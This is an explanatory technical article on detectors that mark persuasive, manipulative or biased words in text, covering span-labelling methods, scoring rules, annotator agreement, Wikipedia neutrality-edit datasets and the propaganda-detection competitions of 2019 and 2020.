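# Detecting Persuasive and Misleading Words in AI-Generated Text: What Word-Level Detectors Find and Where They Fail

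## Marking persuasive and misleading words: the task, the methods and the scores

A word-level detector is a program that marks the words or phrases in a text that persuade, manipulate or mislead. An ordinary text classifier gives one verdict for a whole document, such as "propaganda" or "not propaganda". A word-level detector also shows which phrases support the verdict, so a reader can examine them and disagree. Researchers developed the method mainly on news articles and Wikipedia, and people wrote nearly all of the training text. Language models now also write and summarise news, and it is an open question how well these detectors work on AI-generated text.

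The basic unit in this task is the span, a continuous stretch of text with a definite start and end. A span can be a single word or run over several sentences. Annotators mark spans by hand, and researchers score detectors against the annotators' final marks, called gold labels. Many datasets also label each span with the rhetorical device it uses, called a persuasion technique. Examples are appeal to fear and loaded language, which means words with a strong emotional charge, such as "regime" for "government".

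### Four kinds of wording

Suppose a town is about to vote on a 3% sales tax. A campaigner who writes "Vote yes, because the tax will pay for forty nurses" is using persuasive wording. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, so good arguments count too. In that paper, rational persuasion means offering relevant facts and sound reasons and leaving the other person free to weigh them.

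In an argument for a tax, "Anyone who loves their children will vote yes" is manipulative. It gives no reason to think the tax is good for children, and if it persuades, it does so by making a no vote feel shameful. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting a mental shortcut or by misrepresenting the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says manipulation is also often covert, meaning the target may not realise how or why their judgement is shifting.

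Wording is misleading when it is likely to leave a reader with a false belief, whether or not it contains a false statement. "Burglaries doubled in the last town that brought in this tax" is misleading if the number went from one to two, even though the statement is true. By contrast, "The tax is 30%" is false if the actual rate is different.

These kinds overlap, but spotting each one requires different knowledge. A checker needs to know the facts to spot the error in "The tax is 30%". For the burglary sentence, the checker must also guess what readers will conclude from it. Persuasive wording is the easiest of the four to find, because insults and slogans are visible in the text. Manipulation is harder to identify, because the usual definitions refer to the writer's purpose or the reader's state of mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree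 about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

Intent is an especially difficult criterion to apply when the writer is a language model. The grading instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception by such models, exclude ordinary mistakes and open argument for a position, and require evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids mental states by defining a deceiver as someone who, unlike a persuader, does not behave as though the claim is true. Under that definition, someone can deceive with true statements or omissions. A word-level detector can apply neither test because its only input is the finished text.

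People who build datasets for these detectors therefore limit the task to what a careful reader can judge from the text. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) chose eighteen techniques on that principle in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. They left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side, because annotators would have to consult outside sources to notice it. A missing fact also has no start or end to mark, so omissions suit span marking badly, as Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Span Annotators*.

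*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) is a set of 50 English news articles annotated for nine kinds of "cognitive bias trigger". These are passages likely to set off a known mental shortcut in a generic reader, regardless of the author's intent. The nine exclude confirmation bias because it depends on what a particular reader already believes, so annotators can't tie it to a specific passage.

Even a judgement made "from the text" may require reading the whole text. In *BAIT*, a quoted expert counts as an Authority Bias trigger only if the expert's credential stands in for evidence, so the annotator has to check whether the article supplies evidence elsewhere. Fettach and De Bie gave six 2026 language models the same task, with ten annotated articles as examples. Of the spans the models marked for Authority Bias, 53% were in articles with no such trigger. When the models marked Authority Bias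 in text that no annotator had marked for anything, the passage contained a word like "expert" or "study" 59% of the time, compared with 26% for random passages of the same length. The models seem to have responded to wording that resembles the trigger. But they had only one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook, so the brief instructions may explain some of the errors.

A correctly marked phrase also may not have affected anyone. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some of whom talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A count of manipulative phrases is therefore a poor guide to a text's effect.

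### Labelling every token

The older method marks words with an encoder, a language model that computes a representation of a passage but doesn't generate text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example.

In the example sentence "The corrupt regime has shamelessly raised the tax", the gold spans are "corrupt regime" and "shamelessly". Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("shamelessly" might become "shameless" and "ly"). The encoder then turns each token into a long list of numbers. These numbers also depend on the neighbouring tokens, so "raised" gets different numbers here than in "raised two children". A small extra layer converts each list into a score for each possible label, and the token gets the label with the highest score.

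The common scheme labels each token "begin", "inside" or "outside". A perfect detector would label "corrupt" as "begin", "regime" as "inside", "shamelessly" as "begin" and every other word as "outside". If "shamelessly" is split into two tokens, "ly" gets "inside". Software then joins each "begin" to the "inside" labels that directly follow it, which produces two spans, "corrupt regime" and "shamelessly". Without the "begin" label, two adjacent spans would merge into one. If the detector also has to name the technique, each technique has its own "begin" and "inside" labels.

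The extra layer is useless until it is trained, so researchers fine-tune the model by running it on sentences with gold labels and adjusting its weights to make the right labels score higher. This training requires thousands of hand-marked examples, and the resulting detector reproduces the habits of the people who marked them.

The plain BERT detector of Da San Martino and colleagues used a simpler scheme with nineteen labels, one for each technique and one for "none". This scheme merges adjacent spans of the same technique and allows only one technique per token, although their annotators often found loaded language inside a longer passage that cast doubt on someone. Their model also read at most 210 tokens at a time, while the average article had 914 words, so it could not check, for example, whether an article gave evidence anywhere for an expert's claim.

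One shortcut is to take a whole-text classifier and highlight the words with the largest attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the model uses each word. This requires no marked spans.

### Asking a model for the phrases

The generative models behind chatbots write text and have no built-in way to point to characters 5 to 18 of their input, so the usual method is to ask the model to quote the phrases and then find those quotes in the input.

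Kasner and colleagues put the text, the list of techniques and the annotators' guidelines into a prompt. The model returns a list in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Each entry contains a reason, the quoted phrase and the number of a technique, and software restricts the output so that the format is always valid. The researchers ultimately need a start position, an end position and a technique for every span. The method is zero-shot if the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples and the model has not been trained on the task.

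Then comes the matching. Fettach and De Bie look for each returned phrase in the article in four ways, one after another:

- an exact match
- a match that disregards capital letters
- a match that tolerates differences in spacing
- a fuzzy match, which accepts any stretch of the article at least 80% similar to the phrase

At least 95% of each model's phrases matched the text exactly. At most 0.4% could not be found in it, and these count as errors.

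If "the regime" occurs six times and the model returns it once, it is unclear which occurrence the model marked. Fettach and De Bie prefer an occurrence that no other span of the same category has taken, then one that overlaps a gold span, then the leftmost. They point out that looking at the gold labels cannot make a wrong phrase correct. It can still settle a tie in the model's favour, and a detector in actual use has no gold labels, so the published scores are perhaps slightly too high.

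Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared several other ways of getting positions out of a generative model on four tasks. One task was to find the names of people, places and organisations, scored from 0 to 100 with credit for partial overlap. The open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.7 when asked for character positions, because language models count badly. It scored 70.0 when position numbers were printed into the input, 81.7 when it quoted the phrases, and 82.8 when it copied out the whole text with tags around the spans. Tagging was the most dependable method across the tasks, but it is slow and expensive for a long article because the model has to write out the entire text again.

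Models tend to correct typing errors and capitals when they copy text, so a copied phrase may no longer match the original. In one example from Semin and colleagues, "Saint - Gaudens" came back as "Saint-Gaudens". Their remedy restricts the model, while it is writing a phrase, to tokens that continue some stretch of the input, so every phrase is an exact quotation. Asking the model which occurrence of a repeated phrase it means also helps. On an artificial test full of repetitions, this raised the same Llama model's score from 48.5 to 86.5. None of the four tasks involved persuasion, so these figures measure only how well a model can point to words. Detecting persuasion also requires judging which words to mark.

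### Scoring the marks

Precision is the share of a detector's marks that are right. Recall is the share of the gold labels that the detector finds. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

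We still need to decide when a mark is "right", which is most of the difficulty with spans. In the earlier sentence about the tax, the gold spans are "corrupt regime" and "shamelessly". If a detector marked "corrupt" and "shamelessly raised", most people would call that nearly correct.

Under exact matching, a marked span counts as correct only if its start and end both match those of a gold span. Neither mark does, so precision and recall are both 0 out of 2. F1 is set to 0 by convention because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

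Word-level scoring ignores the boundaries and compares sets of words. The gold words are "corrupt", "regime" and "shamelessly". The detector's words are "corrupt", "shamelessly" and "raised". Two words are in both sets, so precision and recall are both 2/3, and F1 is 0.67.

Overlap-adjusted F1, which Da San Martino and colleagues designed for propaganda spans, gives partial credit by the character, spaces included. For precision, take each span the detector marked and work out what fraction of it lies in a gold span. "Corrupt" has 7 characters and all of them do. "Shamelessly raised" has 18, of which 11 do. Precision is the average of the two fractions:

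Precision = (7/7 + 11/18) / 2 = 0.81

Recall depends on the fraction of each gold span that the detector covered. The detector found 7 of the 14 characters in "corrupt regime" and all 11 in "shamelessly".

Recall = (7/14 + 11/11) / 2 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × 0.81 × 0.75 / (0.81 + 0.75) = 0.78

When spans are labelled with techniques, an overlap counts toward the scores only if the techniques match. If the detector had labelled "corrupt" as name calling and the gold label was loaded language, that mark would add nothing to precision or recall. Precision would drop to 0.31, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.38. Kasner and colleagues call this the hard variant and also report a soft one, which ignores the technique.

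Papers use several other rules, which give different results on the same eight words. Semin and colleagues also credit partial overlap, but they pool all the characters before dividing, so a long span weighs more than a short one. For their span-level score, Fettach and De Bie pair each mark with a gold span and accept the pair if the two share at least half of the characters they cover together. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) propose Span Coverage F1, which counts a mark as right if it lies entirely inside a gold span, and a gold span as found if it contains a whole mark.

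| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 |
| Span Coverage | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Shared words | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Pooled characters | 18/25 | 18/25 | 0.72 |
| Overlap-adjusted, averaged by span | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Pairs with at least half in common | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |

The same output can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the rule, and no rule is always the most lenient. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes two gold spans of 45 characters separated by a gap of 10. A single mark across all 100 characters has a word-level precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.0, but exact matching gives it 0. The rule that requires half in common, which gave the tax sentence full marks, also gives it 0 because the mark shares only 45 of its 100 characters with each gold span. Span Coverage has a different flaw, as it gives a perfect score to a detector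 that marks just one character inside every gold span.

The differences are as large on real annotations. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English texts in which several people had marked language models' errors, held out one person's marks at a time, and scored them against the majority of the others. Exact F1 averaged 0.29 and character F1 averaged 0.65 on the same marks. The marks were for invented content, not persuasion, but the boundaries of a loaded phrase are hardly any clearer. A score of 0.3 could therefore come from a competent human if measured by exact F1, or from a poor detector if measured by character F1.

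Scores also depend on whether the task is naming or locating triggers. Grok 4.5 was the strongest model in *BAIT* at locating them. Given ten example articles, it reached an F1 of 0.68 for naming the triggers in an article, but only 0.28 by characters and 0.24 by spans for locating them. Two human annotators, scored against each other with the same rules, reached 0.75 for naming, and 0.57 by characters and 0.49 by spans for locating. These figures are micro-averages, which pool the counts from all categories, so common categories count for more. Grok's naming score falls to 0.60 as a macro-average, which is the mean of the F1 scores for each category.

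### Why accuracy flatters a detector

Accuracy is the share of all words that a detector labels correctly, including neutral words it leaves unmarked. In the tax sentence, the detector mislabels "regime" and "raised" and labels the other six words correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. A detector that never marks anything would label five of the eight words correctly, an accuracy of 63%.

Whole articles are far more neutral than that sentence. The corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues has 7,485 spans, averaging 47 characters, in 451 articles, averaging 5,587 characters. At most about 14% of the characters lie inside a span, and fewer if spans overlap. A program that marks nothing is therefore at least 86% accurate, but its recall and F1 are both 0.

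Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts the words that both the annotators and the detector leave unmarked. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for marking invented content in text from language models, scores F1 on the marked tokens alone for this reason. A worthless detector can still get a seemingly decent F1 when the marked class is fairly common. In the 2019 propaganda corpus, a program that labels every sentence as propaganda has a precision of 24% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of 0.39.

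### Agreement between annotators

Unmarked text inflates agreement between people too. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) found somewhat higher agreement when it counted by character than by span, since characters that nobody marked count as agreement. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance. The annotators of *BAIT* agreed on whether the Bandwagon Effect was present in 45 of 50 articles, or 90%. But one marked it in three articles and the other in four, so they would have agreed on 87% by chance, and kappa was only 0.23.

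Kappa needs a fixed list of items for both people to judge. Span marking has no such list, because each annotator decides how many spans there are and where they lie. Gamma fills the gap. As *Counting on Consensus* (2026) explains, it looks for the best way to pair one annotator's spans with another's and then measures the remaining differences, in position and in label. The sum of those differences is the disorder, and gamma compares it with the disorder that random marking would produce:

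gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

Gamma is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. The values tend to be low. When four professional annotators independently marked six news articles for Da San Martino and colleagues, gamma was 0.34 for the positions alone and 0.31 with the techniques included. The researchers considered these values low, even for a measure they regard as pessimistic, and changed their procedure. Gamma and F1 are on different scales, so a detector's F1 of 0.39 cannot be read as better than a human gamma of 0.31.

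Gamma is undefined when one of the two people marks nothing, which happens often with short or neutral texts. Kasner and colleagues score those texts separately, as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of spans the other person marked. The score is 1 if neither person marked anything, and 0.25 if one marked nothing and the other marked three spans.

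## Finding the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence

Wikipedia's edit history is an alternative to hand-marked spans because editors already identify biased words in the course of their normal work. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, editors should avoid judgmental language and not state opinions as facts. If an editor changes "these McMansions" to "these homes" and gives NPOV as the reason, we know which word that editor found biased. A program can collect thousands of such edits.

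Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, introduced the task of finding the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence. Their classifier is outdated, but researchers still use their method of collecting labels. They took the full revision histories of all 7,464 articles that editors had ever listed as neutrality disputes, and kept the edits whose comment mentioned POV or NPOV (neutral point of view). They dropped any edit that only added a link, changed fewer than four characters, or had more than five words in its old or new wording. That left 16,819 edits. To train and test the classifier, they used only the roughly 2,200 sentences in which the editor had replaced or deleted a single word.

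### Framing bias and epistemological bias

Framing bias is wording that takes a side or expresses an attitude, and it is close to loaded language. Recasens and colleagues counted 57 cases of it in a sample of 100 edits. One editor changed "liberated" to "captured" in "Israeli forces liberated the eastern half of Jerusalem". Another changed "fantastic reproductions" to "accurate reproductions".

The other 43 were cases of epistemological bias, which is wording that makes a claim seem more or less believable than it should. The researchers divided it by the kind of cue:

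- Factive verbs presuppose that what follows is true. "Research revealed that" a meditation technique produces a unique state became "research indicated that".
- Entailments bring in an extra claim. "Murdered three policemen" means that the killing was unlawful and premeditated, and the editor wrote "killed".
- Assertive verbs affect how certain a statement sounds. "Claimed" casts doubt on the speaker, and "stated" does not.
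- Hedges such as "may" and "possibly" weaken the writer's commitment to a statement.

Entailments were the most common of these, with 25 cases, while factive verbs and hedges had only three and four.

Epistemological bias can make a disputed claim sound established or an accepted claim sound doubtful. One editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" because the claim that followed was in dispute. Another replaced "states" with "points out" because the claim was that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice, which nobody seriously disputes. The same verb can therefore be biased in one sentence and neutral in another, depending on whether the claim is true, so a list of suspicious verbs isn't enough to identify this bias.

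### The 2013 classifier

The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted clues about a word and converts the sum into a probability. Most of the clues came from published lists of hedges, factive and assertive verbs, subjective words, and positive and negative words. The classifier also used the word's part of speech, its grammatical role, up to two words on each side, and how often editors had already changed the same word in that article for neutrality reasons.

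The classifier ranked the words of a sentence and returned the top one. Recasens and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of sentences in which this was the word the editor had changed. Unlike word-by-word accuracy, this score does not rise when the classifier leaves neutral words unmarked. But the task is easier than real detection in one respect, because an editor has already flagged every test sentence.

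On 230 test sentences, the classifier picked the biased word 34% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing and 10% for Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid. With three guesses per sentence, the classifier found it 59% of the time.

People did hardly better than the classifier. Ten crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to find the biased word in each sentence. Their most popular answer was the word the editor had changed in 37% of sentences, and individual answers were right 30% of the time. In "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", both the workers and the classifier chose "eschew", but the editor had changed "orthodox" to "mainstream trinitarian". Words like "orthodox", which are loaded only within a particular dispute, were the hardest for both.

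### A detector that steers a rewriter

In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected far more edits and added a model that rewrites the sentence. They extracted 181,496 before-and-after sentence pairs from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019. They hand-labelled 500 pairs and found a third type, demographic bias, in 12% of them. For example, "a lead programmer usually spends his career" presupposes that programmers are men. Their experiments again used only single-word edits, with about 54,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

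The detector combines BERT with the older word lists. BERT's list of numbers for each word is b, and the word lists produce another, e. The probability that the word is biased is

p = σ(b·W + e·V + c)

where W, V and c are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers also put the article's topic in front of the sentence, because editors make more neutrality edits in history and politics than in meteorology.

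The rewriter is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. It turns each word into a list of numbers, h, and then writes a new sentence. Pryzant and colleagues first trained it to restore neutral sentences from which they had dropped words and in which they had shuffled the rest. They then connected the two models with one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + p × v

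Here v is a single learned list of numbers, the same for every word. If p is near 0, the word reaches the rewriter almost unchanged, and the rewriter tends to copy it. If p is near 1, nearly all of v is added to the word, which the rewriter has learned to treat as a signal to change that word. A person can also select a word by setting p by hand. In a sentence about a man responsible for an "assassination" and a "massacre", selecting "assassination" changed it to "killing", and selecting "massacre" changed it to "incident".

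The two tests of picking the biased word gave these results:

| Method | Recasens and colleagues' sentences | Pryzant and colleagues' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with word lists | 34% | 62% |
| BERT alone | not tested | 74% |
| BERT with word lists and topic | not tested | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 37% | 54% |

The 2013 method improved a great deal with about 30 times as many training sentences, but the crowdworkers' score also rose, so the newer sentences may simply be easier. Adding word lists and topics to BERT made no statistically significant difference at either step. BERT beat the crowdworkers, but only BERT had trained on thousands of choices by Wikipedia editors, so its lead doesn't show that it recognises bias better.

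The full system reproduced the editor's sentence exactly in 45.8% of cases. Deleting only the word that the detector picked did so in 38.2%, so deleting one word is enough to neutralise many of these sentences.

### Prompting a language model with Wikipedia's policy

These systems learned the editors' habits from examples. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose models could apply the policy from a written description. The researchers asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label sentences from Pryzant and colleagues' corpus as biased or neutral. Half the sentences were from before the edit and half from after it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

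Average accuracy was 58%. The best result was 64%, from GPT-4 with 20 worked examples and explanations. Quoting Wikipedia's policy in the prompt made no significant difference. With no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium leaned towards "neutral". *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) reports that a group of BERT models fine-tuned for the task in 2020 reached 71.6% on a different sample of sentences from the same corpus. All three prompted models date from early 2024 or before and are much weaker than those of December 2026, so newer models may score higher than 64%.

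The models did best when a sentence contained an obviously biased word such as "brilliant". Relying on such words also led them to flag neutral sentences. For example, GPT-4 flagged a neutral sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. It labeled the sentence as loaded language, although the word came from the advertisement and not the Wikipedia editor.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. They compared the words it removed with those Wikipedia editors had removed, ignoring very common words. GPT-4 removed most of the words the editors had removed (recall 0.79), but also many words the editors had kept (precision 0.37). When the researchers told it to change as little as possible and did not ask for a critique first, precision rose to 0.47 and recall fell to 0.67. GPT-4 also added more words than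 it removed, whereas the editors mostly deleted words.

In a blind comparison, 147 crowdworkers still chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral one about 70% of the time. The crowdworkers were not Wikipedia editors, and they may have been swayed by GPT-4's having also tidied the grammar and style.

### What an edit leaves unlabelled

An edit records what one person changed on one occasion. Suppose a Wikipedia article contains the sentence "The visionary mayor crushed a cowardly opposition", and an editor deletes only "visionary". "Crushed" and "cowardly" then count as neutral. A detector that marks all three words has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. If the gold labels included all three words, its F1 would be 1. If detectors are allowed one guess per sentence, one that picked "cowardly" would score zero.

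The effect on precision is easy to estimate. Say that 80% of a detector's marks fall on biased words, that editors changed only half of the biased words in those sentences, and that the detector is no more likely to mark the changed words than the others. Then

measured precision = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Incomplete labels barely affect recall, because it depends only on the words the editor did change. High recall with low precision could therefore come from a good detector scored against incomplete labels, or from a careless one that marks too many words. GPT-4's scores probably reflect both. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that it made many needless changes of style but also changed biased words that the editor had missed. In a sentence about a wrestler, for example, one of GPT-4's versions replaced "gimmick" with "persona", while the editor kept "gimmick". Even that case is debatable, since wrestling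 fans use "gimmick" as an ordinary term for a performer's character.

The scores for rewriting have a similar flaw, because they count some acceptable rewrites as errors. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 of their models' errors, and in 42% of them the model had made a different change from the editor's. In "his exploitation of leased labor", for example, the model replaced "exploitation" with "actions" and the editor replaced it with "use". Four-fifths of these differing changes were valid, so about a third of the sampled errors were acceptable rewrites.

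Missing labels also do harm in training. Each time "cowardly" appears as a neutral example, the detector learns to ignore it.

Some of the words that editors change in neutrality edits are not biased. For *WIKIBIAS*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) had annotators check 4,099 sentence pairs from such edits. Of the 5,148 spans that editors had changed, the annotators judged only 3,593, or 70%, to be biased. If the raw edits serve as gold labels, a detector that correctly ignores the other spans loses recall.

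WIKIBIAS corrects this second problem but not the first, because its annotators judged only the wording that an editor had changed. Trained annotators who read whole articles and mark every instance can solve the first problem, but at a much higher cost. The best detector that Zhong and colleagues tested, a version of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.48 by exact match and 0.57 with credit for partial matches. They put human performance at 0.84 by exact match. The real gap between the detector and humans is probably smaller, because the annotators saw the sentence before and after the edit and so knew where the editor had intervened, while the detector saw only the first version.

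The whole-sentence test of the prompted models has a similar problem, because it treats every editor's revision as neutral. One editor strengthened a claim about a clinic offering herbal medicine by changing "can treat" many conditions to "treats". A model that reasonably called the new sentence biased would be marked wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked the effect of noisy labels by switching 5.6% of the "biased" labels to "neutral", and average accuracy hardly changed. But that check only covers edits that had nothing to do with bias, not revised sentences that were still biased.

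### Later tests and uses

Epistemological bias has remained harder to find than framing bias. In 2023 experiments reported in *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a separate classifier on top of Llama 2 for each type of bias. On whole sentences from WIKIBIAS, F1 was 0.75 for framing, 0.52 for epistemological bias and 0.49 for demographic bias. Framing also has by far the most training examples, so difficulty alone does not explain the gap.

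Wikipedia now uses a similar detector, Tone Check, which looks for "peacock" words, meaning promotional or flattering language, in text that people are about to add. It supports 17 languages, according to *AI/ML Request*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker. Another Phabricator page describes a related feature that highlights whole sentences and lets newcomers find the words themselves. That seems a sensible compromise, because people and models often disagree about which words in a sentence are biased.

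Labels from Wikipedia are less useful for detecting bias in other text. Zhong and colleagues ran their detector on political books, news headlines and the 2020 US presidential debates, and compared the words it marked with those marked by crowdworkers in 50 sentences from each source. F1 for partial matches ranged from 0.15 to 0.38. In the debates, the detector repeatedly marked "I" and "we", which are signs of opinion in an encyclopedia but ordinary in a speech. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) advises against using such models to compare Wikipedia with other texts without further evaluation, because they may pick up differences in style rather than tone.

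*AutoJourn* (2026) describes a tool that writes news with language models, then neutralises it with rewriters trained on Pryzant and colleagues' corpus of Wikipedia edits. In tests that included sentences from that corpus, the rewriters reduced the probability of bias by 82% to 92%, as estimated by another bias detector rather than by readers. A rewriter could achieve the same reduction by removing words that raise the detector's estimate, even if readers found the new version no fairer.

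## Propaganda techniques in news: how people mark them and how trained models copy the marks

Researchers can pay people to mark whole texts, which avoids the gaps that Wikipedia edits leave. In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues had professional annotators read news articles and mark every phrase that used a propaganda technique. The marked articles are known as the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. Teams of researchers trained detectors on extended versions of it in two competitions, in 2019 and 2020.

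### The articles and the annotators

The 451 articles come from 48 news outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that profiles news sources, rates 13 of these outlets as propagandistic, and those 13 supplied 372 of the articles. One of them, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133, almost 30% of the corpus. Much of the text used to train a detector on this corpus is therefore in the style of a few websites.

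Earlier researchers usually gave every article the label of its outlet. These labels are unreliable because a propagandistic outlet may publish neutral articles to gain credibility, and a respected outlet sometimes promotes an agenda.

Da San Martino and colleagues decided against crowdsourcing the annotation for two reasons. In early trials, the average annotator could not keep personal opinion out of the judgement and was unlikely to call a text propaganda if they shared its views. Learning the eighteen definitions also takes a long time. The researchers instead hired six people from A Data Pro, a company that annotates text professionally.

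The annotators followed a flowchart of questions that led to one of the techniques. They were told to mark as little text as possible and to set aside their own feelings. Marked spans could overlap. In an article about a presidential speech, for example, they marked "not looking as though Trump killed his grandma" as exaggeration, and "killed his grandma" inside it as loaded language.

### What the agreement figures measure

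After annotators showed low agreement on positions in the pilot (a gamma of 0.34), the researchers switched to a two-stage procedure. First, two annotators marked the same article independently. Then they met with a third person, the consolidator, to discuss every mark and settle on the gold labels. Two such teams each covered about half of the articles, and the annotation took 395 hours of work in total.

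In the first stage, the pairs agreed no better than in the pilot. Gamma was 0.30 for one pair and 0.34 for the other on positions alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when techniques were included.

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the second competition, reports much higher agreement, about 0.6. But it compares each annotator's own marks with the gold labels, which that annotator had helped to decide. The figure therefore measures how much of each annotator's work was kept after discussion, and two new annotators working separately might still agree at only about 0.3. When the comparison took techniques into account, gamma ranged from 0.39 for one annotator to 0.74 for another.

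Most of the disagreement came from 11,122 phrases that only one of the two annotators had marked. After discussion, 5,921 of them (53%) remained, so they must make up about four-fifths of the corpus's 7,485 gold labels. Da San Martino and colleagues concluded that annotators mostly overlooked phrases and seldom gave the same phrase different labels. Agreement was only slightly lower when the technique also had to match, which supports this. But nearly half of the 11,122 phrases were dropped after discussion, so the annotators must often have disagreed about whether a phrase was propaganda.

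### Two competitions

The first detectors for the corpus were weak. Plain BERT reached an overlap-adjusted F1 of 0.38 for finding spans, and 0.21 when it also had to identify the technique. The best model added a classifier that estimates whether the whole sentence contains propaganda, then multiplies the scores for every word by a weight based on that estimate. If the weight is zero, the model marks nothing in that sentence. For finding spans, this raised precision from 0.40 to 0.44 and slightly lowered recall, giving an F1 of 0.39. When the model also had to identify the technique, F1 was 0.23.

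The first competition added 47 articles and kept all eighteen techniques. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, report a best F1 of 0.25 for both finding propaganda passages and naming their techniques. The winning team, newspeak, fine-tuned BERT to label each word, one sentence at a time. Repeating examples of the rarest techniques during training was crucial to its result.

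Because the scores were so low, the organisers split the problem into two tasks for SemEval-2020, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions. In the first, systems had to find the spans without naming a technique. In the second, they received the gold spans and had to name the technique. The corpus had grown to 536 articles with 8,981 labelled spans. The organisers merged whataboutism, straw man and red herring into one class, merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, and dropped deliberate vagueness, which left fourteen classes.

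Of the 250 teams that signed up, 44 submitted results on the test articles. The leaders in both tasks were teams from the Japanese company Hitachi and the Polish company Applica.ai (ApplicaAI), and a Russian-Qatari team called aschern. The organisers later found a bug in their scoring software, and these are the corrected scores:

| System | Precision (finding) | Recall (finding) | F1 (finding) | F1 (naming) |
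|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ApplicaAI | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| aschern | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

The baseline for finding spans marks random stretches of text, and the baseline for naming techniques uses only a span's length. In the naming task, F1 is the share of spans that a system names correctly. A score of 0.64 is less impressive than it looks, because about a third of the labels in the 2019 corpus are loaded language, so a program that always gave that label would be right about a third of the time. Systems in the naming task are also given the exact boundaries of every phrase. The competition had no combined score for finding and naming, though a real detector has to do both.

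All these scores are out of date because the leading systems used language models from 2018 and 2019. Researchers have since tested prompted models and newer trained detectors on the same corpus.

### How the leading systems worked

The simplest of the three is the one that Chernyavskiy, Ilvovsky and Nakov (2020), in *aschern at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, describe. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, to label each word as "begin", "inside" or "outside". A model that chooses each label separately can produce impossible sequences, such as "inside" straight after "outside". They therefore added a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that also learns a score for each pair of neighbouring labels and picks the sequence with the highest total:

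total = sum of the word scores + sum of the pair scores

Suppose the model is reading "corrupt regime". For "corrupt", it gives "outside" 1.2 and "begin" 1.0. For "regime", it gives "inside" 2.0 and "outside" 0.5. Taken separately, the best labels are "outside" and "inside", which is impossible. If the CRF has learned a pair score of −10 for that combination and 0 for the others, the totals are:

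- outside, inside: 1.2 + 2.0 − 10 = −6.8
- outside, outside: 1.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.7
- begin, inside: 1.0 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.0

The CRF picks the last sequence and so marks the whole phrase.

The team trained two such models from different random starting points and kept every span that either one marked, merging any that overlapped. A simple rule then cleaned up punctuation and quotation marks at the edges of the spans. On the development articles, which teams used to tune their systems, RoBERTa alone had an F1 of 0.478. Adding the CRF raised it to 0.488, adding the second model raised it to 0.496, and the clean-up raised it to 0.499.

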